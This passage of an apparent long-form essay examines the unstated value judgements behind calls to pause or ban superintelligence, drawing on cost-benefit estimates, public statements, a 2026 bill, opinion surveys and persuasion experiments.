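6. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is $517 billion.

The package is therefore worth its cost even if we give no weight to foreigners and future generations. The second step is the least certain, since it is a judgement rather than a measurement. If we count only Americans alive today, the package breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.08 points, so it would not be worth its cost if the true reduction were half what Shulman and Thornley assumed. But they chose cautious numbers throughout, and their best estimate of the reduction is 0.5 points.

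They also had a political reason for dropping the longtermist premise, which is that it could justify policies voters would not tolerate for long. A government that saw the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists to abandon their research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund both.

### What changes when the premise goes

Dropping a premise may change how much action is justified, even if the first few recommendations stay the same. The earlier example was a measure that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If every life is valued at $7 million, the most that the measure is worth depends on whose lives are counted.

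| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Worth spending up to |
|---|---|---|
| 330 million Americans | 330 | $2.3 billion |
| 8 billion people alive today | 8,000 | $56 billion |
| Those 8 billion and 100 trillion future people | About 100 million | About $700 trillion |

The last figure is several times what the whole world produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the extra spending would achieve little, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test. In one of their illustrations, a dangerous engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. A measure that halves the first chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. Another measure that halves the second chance then lowers it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

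They would also let governments spend whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. They think that if each American were willing to give $5 a year, the resulting $1.65 billion a year could build extensive refuges where survivors could start to rebuild civilisation.

This reply works well for safety research and disease monitoring, which both kinds of ethics favour. It is less convincing for a long pause in AI development, because much of the loss would be medicines and wealth that people alive today would miss. In Bostrom's models, which count only existing people, the best wait is often much shorter than it would be on an impersonal view. A longtermist who drops her premise may therefore win allies who want to end the pause long before she does.

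In a comment on Alexander's post, the philosopher William MacAskill called agreement between the two groups "a very fragile state of affairs". People who care mainly about the present might hear that AI is important, decide that the danger is small compared with what a well-behaved AI could do for them, and try to speed AI up. If progress slowed instead, people who had joined because they feared for their own lives might lose interest.

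MacAskill preferred to promote goals, because people who accept only a recommended means may choose a different one when circumstances change. He compared recommending only a means to telling people to eat less meat for their health. They might replace beef with chicken, which would be bad for animals because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.

### Two short public statements

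On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The word "should" makes this a value judgement, but the statement leaves out why extinction would be bad, how likely it is, and what anyone ought to do about it.

The omissions were deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He thought that listing 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

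The Center for AI Safety's statement on AI extinction risk attracted signatures from people in different fields. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta signed. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed and explained that he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier.

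Sam Altman signed this statement, although he had criticised the pause letter two months earlier. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail appealed to executives like him because it let them advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on it. A statement that doesn't mention policy can bring together people who share a worry, but it can also let someone express that worry without giving anything up.

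The phrase "global priority" also leaves unstated how much should be done. Shulman and Thornley put US spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and spending to prevent an AI catastrophe at below $100 million a year. One signatory could have wanted the AI spending to increase thirtyfold, while another could have wanted only a place for the issue on the agenda at international summits.

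The Future of Life Institute published a more specific statement on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work would be done "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

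*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes signatories who had very different reasons for signing. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt did not want AI to imitate people, "groom our kids" or make fortunes from advertising. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction.

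This looks somewhat like an overlapping consensus, but the signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

People who sign may also disagree about how much risk "safely" allows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk should be very low, though not zero, before anyone builds superintelligence. Anna would want it below one in a million, while Ben might sign and accept 2 percent.

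Mowshowitz also describes a dispute about whether such statements are worth making. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", because he thought it would require a global body with enormous power. Alexander replied that people can establish that they care about something before they come up with plans. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

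Tegmark is right that a movement can start without a finished law. But someone eventually had to choose a minimum working age, and people who had all opposed child labour could disagree about whether a 14-year-old should be allowed to work on her parents' farm.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. They could not leave as much unspecified as the signatories had.

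Even the bill's definition of superintelligence was hard to settle. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The version they introduced about three weeks later covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A system that only equalled people at many tasks would have been illegal under the first wording but not under this part of the second. Both wordings also cover AI that could disempower humanity, whatever else it can do.

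Other people who want to slow AI down have filled in the details differently. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies where AI is heading, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty to show what the prohibition in the October statement could look like in practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

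| Question | October 2025 statement | Sanders and Casar's bill | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Very large training runs and some AI research |
| For how long? | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | The ban is permanent; the wider pause lasts until federal rules are in place | Until the work is safe, potentially decades |
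| Who decides? | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | Congress and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A council led at first by the United States and China |

Someone could sign the October statement and reject either plan. Russell described the statement as a demand for safety measures, which fits poorly with a permanent ban. A nationalist who signed might refuse to give China a seat on a council that controls American research. Someone who signed because she wanted the public to have a say might ask which public, since most of the people superintelligence would affect cannot vote for Congress.

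The plans also differ in how openly their sponsors discuss what people would give up. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, when a driver should hit the brakes. The press release does not mention that pausing AI may delay cures, whereas a driver who brakes at a cliff loses nothing. President Trump stressed the growth that could be lost, telling the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

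Scher and colleagues state both the drawbacks of their proposed treaty and the value that they think justifies accepting them. They admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead and creating some risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. But they do not say whether they would accept a 1 percent chance, so a government could not tell from their argument when to end the halt.

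The bill still attracted people who disagreed about the danger, as Sunstein would have expected. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe thought that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. By endorsing the bill, both men backed a permanent ban, a new federal department and prison sentences of up to 20 years, without having to settle which of them was right or whether future generations count.

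## Whether the public and experts share the unstated values

Truong and colleagues inferred that podcast guests see their unstated moral premises as uncontroversial. Surveys can ask people about each value directly to test whether the premises are uncontroversial, but most opinion polls about AI don't.

### What polls of concern measure

Large majorities of Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published a week later, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

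Concern about AI depends on both a forecast of what will happen and a value judgment about how bad it would be. One person may be very concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, and another because he thinks it is unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance is alarming. A third may think extinction would be just as bad but report no concern because she thinks AI is harmless.

People differ even in what worries them about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), the 57 percent of respondents who rated AI's risks to society as high were asked for their main reason. The most common, given by 27 percent of this group, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Another 18 percent mentioned the accuracy of information, and 17 percent doubted that people could control AI. One woman wrote that overcoming hardship is essential to forming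 our character. Her concern is about what makes a life good and has little to do with survival.

The AP-NORC pollsters also asked what the government should prioritise. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The parties differed on other goals, with Republicans more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats the environment. But respondents could call every goal important, so their answers don't show what they would give up for any of them.

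People's reasons for disagreeing can be more informative. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The first reason is at least partly a value judgement about how much weight extinction deserves.

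### Extinction as a bad outcome

The simplest value in the debate is that human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample, 579 people in all, whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In each sample, 66 to 70 percent said bad, 7 to 9 percent said good, and 21 to 27 percent said neither.

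Some people who chose "neither" may have been picturing a painless end or answering carelessly, though in two of the three samples the researchers removed people who failed an attention check. When an earlier survey offered only "bad" and "not bad", 78 percent of 183 Americans chose "bad".

It is therefore roughly accurate to call this value uncontroversial, since very few people want humanity to end. But if these samples are typical, around a quarter of listeners may be indifferent to whether it does, far more than the handful of podcast guests who were content for machines to outlive us.

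### Extinction as uniquely bad

Anna needs a stronger premise, that extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how many people agree by turning Derek Parfit's thought experiment into a survey. Participants read about three outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population.
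- A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Most gave the order above, and only they went on to the main question, which asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Those who chose the last two found extinction uniquely bad.

Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. Participants who read a third version were asked to remember the long-term consequences, and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after the larger one. In a fourth, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

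| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The samples contained 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The American and student surveys were the team's own replications. The main results held up in both, except that the American figure for the sterility version was not significantly higher than for the basic version. Coleman's team, which also included Lucius Caviola, later repeated the question about whether extinction is bad but not the comparison of three outcomes, so a replication by unconnected researchers would still be valuable.

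The question is fairly demanding. If eight billion people are alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and the larger one also kills the remaining 1.6 billion and ends the species. To find the second difference greater, a participant has to think the lost future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it was as bad as three billion deaths would count as not finding extinction uniquely bad, even though she gave the future a lot of weight.

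Many participants also seem not to have thought about the future until someone mentioned it, since a short reminder doubled the figure in both countries. The reminder told people what to consider, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But Coleman and colleagues found that when people choose from a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the ones they endorse most strongly include the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations. People apparently hold these values but tend to think first of the victims.

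This premise is controversial. Only about one in five members of the public accepted it without a prompt, compared with 24 of the 28 people who answered the basic version and had made existential risk their main cause. This second group is small, and the researchers recruited it through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. Still, these are the people most likely to argue in public about extinction, and someone who spends her days among them could easily overestimate how many other people share her view, an error known as the false consensus effect.

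### The chance of disaster people would accept

One person might accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in exchange for AI's benefits, while another might accept a few percent. There seems to be no good survey that asks people what chance they would accept, so nobody knows which of the two is closer to the public.

Coleman and colleagues came nearest to testing this. They asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 percent in one American sample and 40 percent in China, and 20 and 22 percent among Americans in the control groups of two later experiments. Median estimates of the actual chance of extinction were far lower, at 5 percent among American participants and 15 percent among Chinese participants.

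The level of risk at which people would make preventing extinction the top priority is different from the highest level they would accept. Someone could find a 5 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and still put healthcare first because she thinks governments know how to improve hospitals. In another American sample, preventing extinction ranked sixth out of eight issues, just behind law and order and ahead of transport.

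The answers also look unstable. In the sample with the 30 percent median, 71.4 percent of participants set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that extinction should not be the top priority. Yet 62.7 percent agreed that it should be, so at least 34 percent of participants must have contradicted themselves.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers first asked half of them about a risk to a city of one million people. The extra question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it had no detectable effect on how people wanted to divide resources between preventing extinction and other issues. Because the threshold shifted so easily and so little else changed with it, people probably make up the number when asked.

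Pollsters have asked about trade-offs in vaguer terms. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a 2025 Harris poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that about 80 percent of voters preferred careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

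Support looks much weaker when the question makes the downside of caution explicit. Public First polled 2,064 Americans for Politico in September 2026. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), 43 percent found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37 percent would take the risk for American leadership. Voters in the Fox poll also weighed caution against competition, but the pollsters did not ask them to accept falling behind. The two polls also differ in date and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

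In the same Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 percent wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems (The Blaze, 2026). At least 15 percent therefore saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. They may have been willing to run the risk or doubted that a pause would help.

None of these questions includes a probability or covers medicines, the benefit that matters most to Ben. Other industries put figures on acceptable risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A 2 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, would be about one in 5,000 a year. Anna's limit is not unusual by that standard, and Ben's would be hard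 to defend.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. A company can state exactly when it will add safeguards without stating how large a chance of disaster it accepts.

There is enough evidence to call a general preference for caution uncontroversial in the United States, but not to say this of any particular limit. Many people may have no limit in mind.

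### Future people and AI systems as beings who count

Anna's calculation assumes that it is good for more happy people to exist. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better), the average answer was 4.45, close to the midpoint, and the spread was wide. Anyone who argues from the trillions of people who might live later therefore relies on a premise that ordinary listeners disagree about.

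Views on AI systems are at least as divided. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI that can feel or perceive. Both groups were split over whether people should protect the welfare of such systems for the systems' own sake. Support for protecting them was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

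The researchers also asked respondents how confident they would need to be that a system had experiences before granting it any moral consideration. The median answer was 67 percent for the public and 65 percent for AI researchers. Someone who weighs interests by their probability would disagree with thresholds this high, since she would see even a 10 percent chance that a system can suffer as a reason to give it some consideration.

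The public and AI researchers differed more over whether to create AI with subjective experience. Among the public, 41 percent agreed that developers should never choose to build it, and 31 percent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 17 percent agreed and 59 percent disagreed. The gap may reflect different values, but it may also reflect different forecasts, because the public was more likely to think that such AI would be more dangerous to humanity.

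Opinion could also shift as systems become more lifelike. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected experts' forecasts of how many citizens will eventually favour moral protections for digital minds (computer systems that have experiences). The median forecast was that half will support basic protection from harm and 30 percent will support civil rights beyond that. These forecasts are guesses, and only 50 experts answered each question.

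Evidence about AI successors is even weaker. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes people who favour succession, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the public agrees. The extinction surveys do not settle this. Coleman's team described extinction as a future in which "no human being will ever live anymore", so a participant who called that bad may have been picturing an empty planet rather than one inhabited by AI successors.

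Researchers could easily adapt Schubert's method by asking people to compare three futures: humanity survives, humanity dies out and leaves a thriving civilisation of conscious machines, or humanity dies out and leaves nothing. Someone who thought the machines made up for most of the loss would see a small difference between the first two futures and a large one between the last two.

For now, neither "only humans count" nor "all minds count equally" should be called uncontroversial. Most people would probably reject being replaced by AI, but that is a guess.

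### Who has the right to decide

A call to stop AI also depends on a view about who may make that decision. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent chose state governments and 24 percent chose Congress. Eleven percent chose the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation.

Some of these voters may have been judging competence rather than legitimacy. A person could think that Congress has the right to regulate AI but that engineers would do it better. But in the Quinnipiac poll nine months later, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. No answer to the question of who should decide came near a majority, so a speaker who says "we should stop" cannot assume that her listeners agree on who should make that decision.

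### What AI researchers value

The best-known surveys of AI researchers mostly asked for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. On one version of the question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

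Two other results bear more directly on values. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, according to the passage quoted in BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*. Their disagreement about the pace of progress could come from different values, like Anna and Ben's, or from different forecasts.

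The sample may also over-represent people who accept the survey's assumptions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In response to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77 percent of respondents were concerned about misinformation, and that 54 percent thought AI had more benefits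 than risks, while 9 percent thought the reverse.

The 3 percent figure is consistent with the median forecast of 5 percent. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might still name misinformation because it is already happening. But if she weighed outcomes as Anna does, a 5 percent chance of losing the whole future would outweigh every other worry. So either most researchers put the chance much lower than the 2023 survey suggests, or few of them weigh extinction as Anna does, or both. The answers also predate most of the recent progress in AI, and researchers' worries may have changed since.

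The heads of some leading companies have given higher estimates. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at about 10 to 25 percent in interviews while continuing to build advanced AI. This could mean that they tolerate a risk of that size, or that each believes his rivals would go ahead anyway and be less careful, so stopping would not remove the risk. The Blaze reported that by September 2026 all three had called for a slower pace.

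One survey, for a report by AAAI (2025), asked 475 researchers, mostly academics, whether they would put more priority on designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or on pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. According to van der Weij's summary, 77 percent chose the acceptable balance. Anna and Ben would both have chosen it, because the question left each respondent to decide what "acceptable" meant.

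## What unstated values do to persuasion and to disputes between the camps

Experiments on persuasion mostly suggest that leaving values out doesn't help an advocate persuade people, even though a speaker who never defines an "acceptable" risk can win applause from both Anna and Ben. But the differences in these experiments are small, and most of the experiments are about subjects such as dental care and consumer products, not AI.

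### Letting listeners complete the argument

Aristotle's speakers relied on the audience to supply what it already believed. An advocate might also hope that listeners who supply a premise will take an active part in the argument, and so may end up more convinced than if the speaker had spelled everything out, as O'Keefe explains in *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*. Leaving premises unstated also gives critics less to attack, because each stated premise enlarges what argumentation theorists call the "disagreement space", the claims that a listener could challenge.

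Suppose a podcast guest says that AI may kill everyone, so we should stop building it. A listener who shares Anna's values will add her own limit on acceptable risk without examining it, because she already holds it. If the guest had said that nobody may take a risk greater than one in a million, she might have wondered whether she applies that rule to anything else.

But Ben would supply a limit of a few percent and might become more confident that development should continue. Someone else might supply no limit and remember the forecast as an interesting fact with no bearing on policy.

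Advertisers and public health officials face the same problem. O'Keefe points out in *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) that people often recommend an action by describing its results, without saying that those results are good. A carmaker that advertises great mileage, for example, assumes that buyers want to save fuel. The more the audience wants the result, the better such an argument works. American audiences respond better to advertisements saying a watch will help them stand out, while Chinese audiences respond better to ones saying it will help them fit in.

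O'Keefe describes an experiment on diabetes screening in which people who gave little thought to the future were more persuaded by a message about immediate benefits and distant drawbacks. People who thought about the future a lot were more persuaded when the benefits were distant and the drawbacks immediate. A campaigner who promises that slowing AI down will protect people in the year 3000 should expect a similar split in the audience.

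### What happens when speakers spell things out

Researchers test the effect of omission by writing two versions of a message, one of which omits something the other states, and comparing how much each changes people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. O'Keefe pooled many of these experiments, and the table shows the results as reported in O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. A positive correlation means the fuller message persuaded more.

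| What the fuller message adds | Studies | Average correlation | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall conclusion | 17 | 0.102 | −0.185 to 0.373 |
| A more specific recommendation | 18 | 0.101 | −0.158 to 0.347 |
| Premises and supporting reasons | 18 | 0.138 | −0.113 to 0.372 |
| The sources of its information | 13 | 0.072 | −0.112 to 0.251 |

The fuller message does better in every row. If two versions of a message together persuade half of their listeners, a correlation of 0.138 means that the version with full reasons persuades about 57 percent of its listeners and the shorter one about 43 percent.

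The last column is less encouraging, because it shows that in a new study, stating one's reasons could plausibly have any effect from a moderate disadvantage (44 percent against 56) to a large advantage (69 percent against 31). Such uncertainty is normal in persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 choices in writing messages, such as whether to use humour, and the likely range of effects included zero for 28 of them. A speaker cannot count on an advantage from stating her reasons, but she has even less reason to expect one from leaving them out.

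The pooled experiments also cover much more than values. The "reasons" in the third row include facts and evidence as well as what Toulmin called warrants. So the 0.138 is an average over many kinds of premise, and stating a moral premise might have a larger or smaller effect. Stating one that nearly everybody accepts, such as "human extinction would be bad", may not make an argument any more persuasive.

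In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), O'Keefe found that stating the conclusion helped about as much with people who opposed the speaker's view as with people who favoured it, and found no sign that speakers should be less explicit with a hostile audience. It also helped about equally with less-educated and better-educated listeners. Stating the conclusion may help because some listeners would otherwise miss it, an explanation that Cruz (1991) set out to test in *Factors Affecting the Suasory Force of Implicit and Explicit Conclusions*.

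O'Keefe's figures on opposing arguments bear more closely on trade-offs. Across 42 studies, speakers who raised an opposing argument and refuted it were slightly more persuasive than speakers who ignored it, with a correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, speakers who raised one and left it unanswered were slightly less persuasive, at −0.05. Someone who wants to pause AI might therefore gain a little by admitting that a pause would delay new medicines, provided she explains why the delay is worth it, and that explanation has to include a value. However, arguing that an objection is outweighed is not quite the same as refuting it, and listeners may find her answer less satisfying.

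### Appealing to the audience's own values

A speaker can also state a value that the audience holds instead of leaving values out. Psychologists call this moral reframing, and the best-known experiments are by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. Stanford News (2015) reported that conservatives found an argument for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it called same-sex couples proud and patriotic Americans than when it appealed to fairness and equality. Moral reframing also made conservatives more receptive to national health insurance and liberals more receptive to high military spending.

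Few people appeal to their audience's values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered those who succeeded a chance to win $50. Only 9 percent of the arguments appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals, while 74 percent appealed to liberal values. About a third contradicted a conservative value, for example by telling readers that their religion should have no influence on the law.

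Matching a message to an audience's values is no more reliable than the other techniques. O'Keefe and Hoeken analysed 67 comparisons and found that messages drawing on the audience's cultural values had an average advantage of 0.073. In a new study, the effect would likely fall between −0.223 and 0.357. Cultural values differ from the moral values of political camps, but these results are a reason not to expect too much of reframing.

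A campaigner could easily reframe the case for slowing AI down to suit her audience. She might tell conservatives that it would protect human dignity and the nation's control over its own future, and tell liberals that a few rich companies should not gamble with everyone's lives. But if her real concern is for distant generations, her allies' reasons for supporting a slowdown may stop applying before hers do. Any agreement in which people leave their reasons unstated has the same weakness.

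### Moral and practical arguments against algorithms

The experiments closest to the AI debate concern two existing technologies. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tried to turn Americans against crime-surveillance technology in one study (2,151 people) and hiring algorithms in another (1,590 people). Participants first read a neutral description of the technology and gave their opinions. About a week later, some read a moral argument that the technology was harmful or biased, or that it violated people's freedom. Others read a practical argument that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group reread the neutral description.

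The moral arguments and the practical argument both persuaded people. The moral arguments also made people connect their opinions more closely to their beliefs about right and wrong, while the practical argument weakened that connection, although only marginally in the first study.

People tend to treat their moral convictions as something like objective facts. Kodapanakkal and colleagues compare asking them to compromise on these convictions to asking them to compromise on the answer to 2 + 2. In the team's third study, with 1,015 people, a moral argument against hiring algorithms made participants less willing to compromise, both in their answers to questions and in a game played for money. The effects were probably modest, since the team planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, based on the effects of similar messages in the second study.

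The practical argument contained a value too, so these results don't necessarily favour leaving values out. Anyone who rejects an algorithm because it is expensive thinks that wasting money is bad. The moral arguments added claims of harm and wrongdoing, and the researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that anger and disgust made people base their attitudes more on morality. A person can state a value about AI without provoking anger or disgust. For example, the value judgement "I would wait five more years for new medicines to halve the chance of extinction" leaves much more room for bargaining than "Only a monster would build this."

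Moral conviction also has uses. Kodapanakkal and colleagues note that it makes people more likely to take part in politics and collective action. A campaigner for a permanent ban on superintelligence may want followers who refuse to compromise, but a mediator would not want either side to refuse.

Hiring algorithms threaten jobs and fairness, and people may react differently to a threat to everyone's survival. To test this, researchers could give all participants the same forecast of extinction and vary only what follows it. One group would read no value judgement, another that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives, and a third how much delay the writer would accept to lower the risk. The researchers could then measure how many people in each group supported a pause and what terms they would accept to end it.

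### Arguing over a number that would not settle the dispute

When two people have different values and don't know it, they may argue about a forecast that cannot settle their dispute. In the earlier calculation, building was worthwhile for Ben if the chance of extinction was below about 5 percent, and for Anna only if it was below about 0.1 percent, even setting aside her separate rule against any risk above one in a million.

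At any probability between those two thresholds, Ben will want to build and Anna will want to stop. Suppose Ben initially thinks the chance is 1 percent and Anna thinks it is 4 percent. They could argue about training methods and past technologies for a year, agree on 2 percent, and still disagree about what to do. Evidence would settle that disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate outside that range. At 10 percent, for example, both would want to stop.

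People who disagree about values may not notice that they do, because they can always find more to discuss about a forecast. One warning sign is that someone's forecast changes a lot but her recommendation does not. This can happen for good reasons, since a person who thinks the risk has fallen from 30 to 15 percent may still find it far too high, but it means that her dispute with her opponent was not about the number.

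The opposite mistake is to assume a difference in values that doesn't exist. A pessimist may decide that an optimist doesn't care whether people survive, when the optimist only thinks the danger is remote. Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues report in *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents* that Americans assume their ideological opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons for their positions. Someone who can't think of a good reason for a view can easily attribute it to bad motives.

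Some apparent differences in values may also come from different beliefs about who is at risk. Womick, Kubin and colleagues conclude from the twelve studies in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is especially vulnerable to harm, and that this helps explain their moral disagreements. Something similar may divide people who worry about biased algorithms from people who worry about extinction. A critic who calls talk of extinction a distraction may care about future people as much as her opponent does, but believe that they are in much less danger than today's welfare claimants.

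### Telling causal disputes from moral ones

A mediator needs to know which kind of disagreement she faces. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, tested whether ordinary people can tell. In their first study, 95 American participants read a short conversation between two managers about opening a daycare centre at work.

In one version, the managers disagreed about consequences. One thought the centre might reduce absenteeism, and the other thought it would expose the company to lawsuits. In the other version, they disagreed about what was right. One said a company that calls itself a family should act like one, and the other thought it unfair to spend company money on something that would benefit only some employees. Participants then rated how much the dispute came from different beliefs about causes and how much from different values. The last row of the table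 comes from a later study, which gave some participants no explanation for the disagreement.

| What participants read | Rating for different causal beliefs (1 to 5) | Rating for different values (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Managers argue about consequences | 4.08 | 2.15 |
| Managers argue about what is right | 3.26 | 3.54 |
| Managers disagree for unstated reasons | 3.94 | 3.50 |

Participants easily recognised the causal dispute. They were much less sure about the moral one, where the two ratings were too close for the researchers to be confident that they differed. When nobody explained the disagreement, participants leaned towards a causal explanation.

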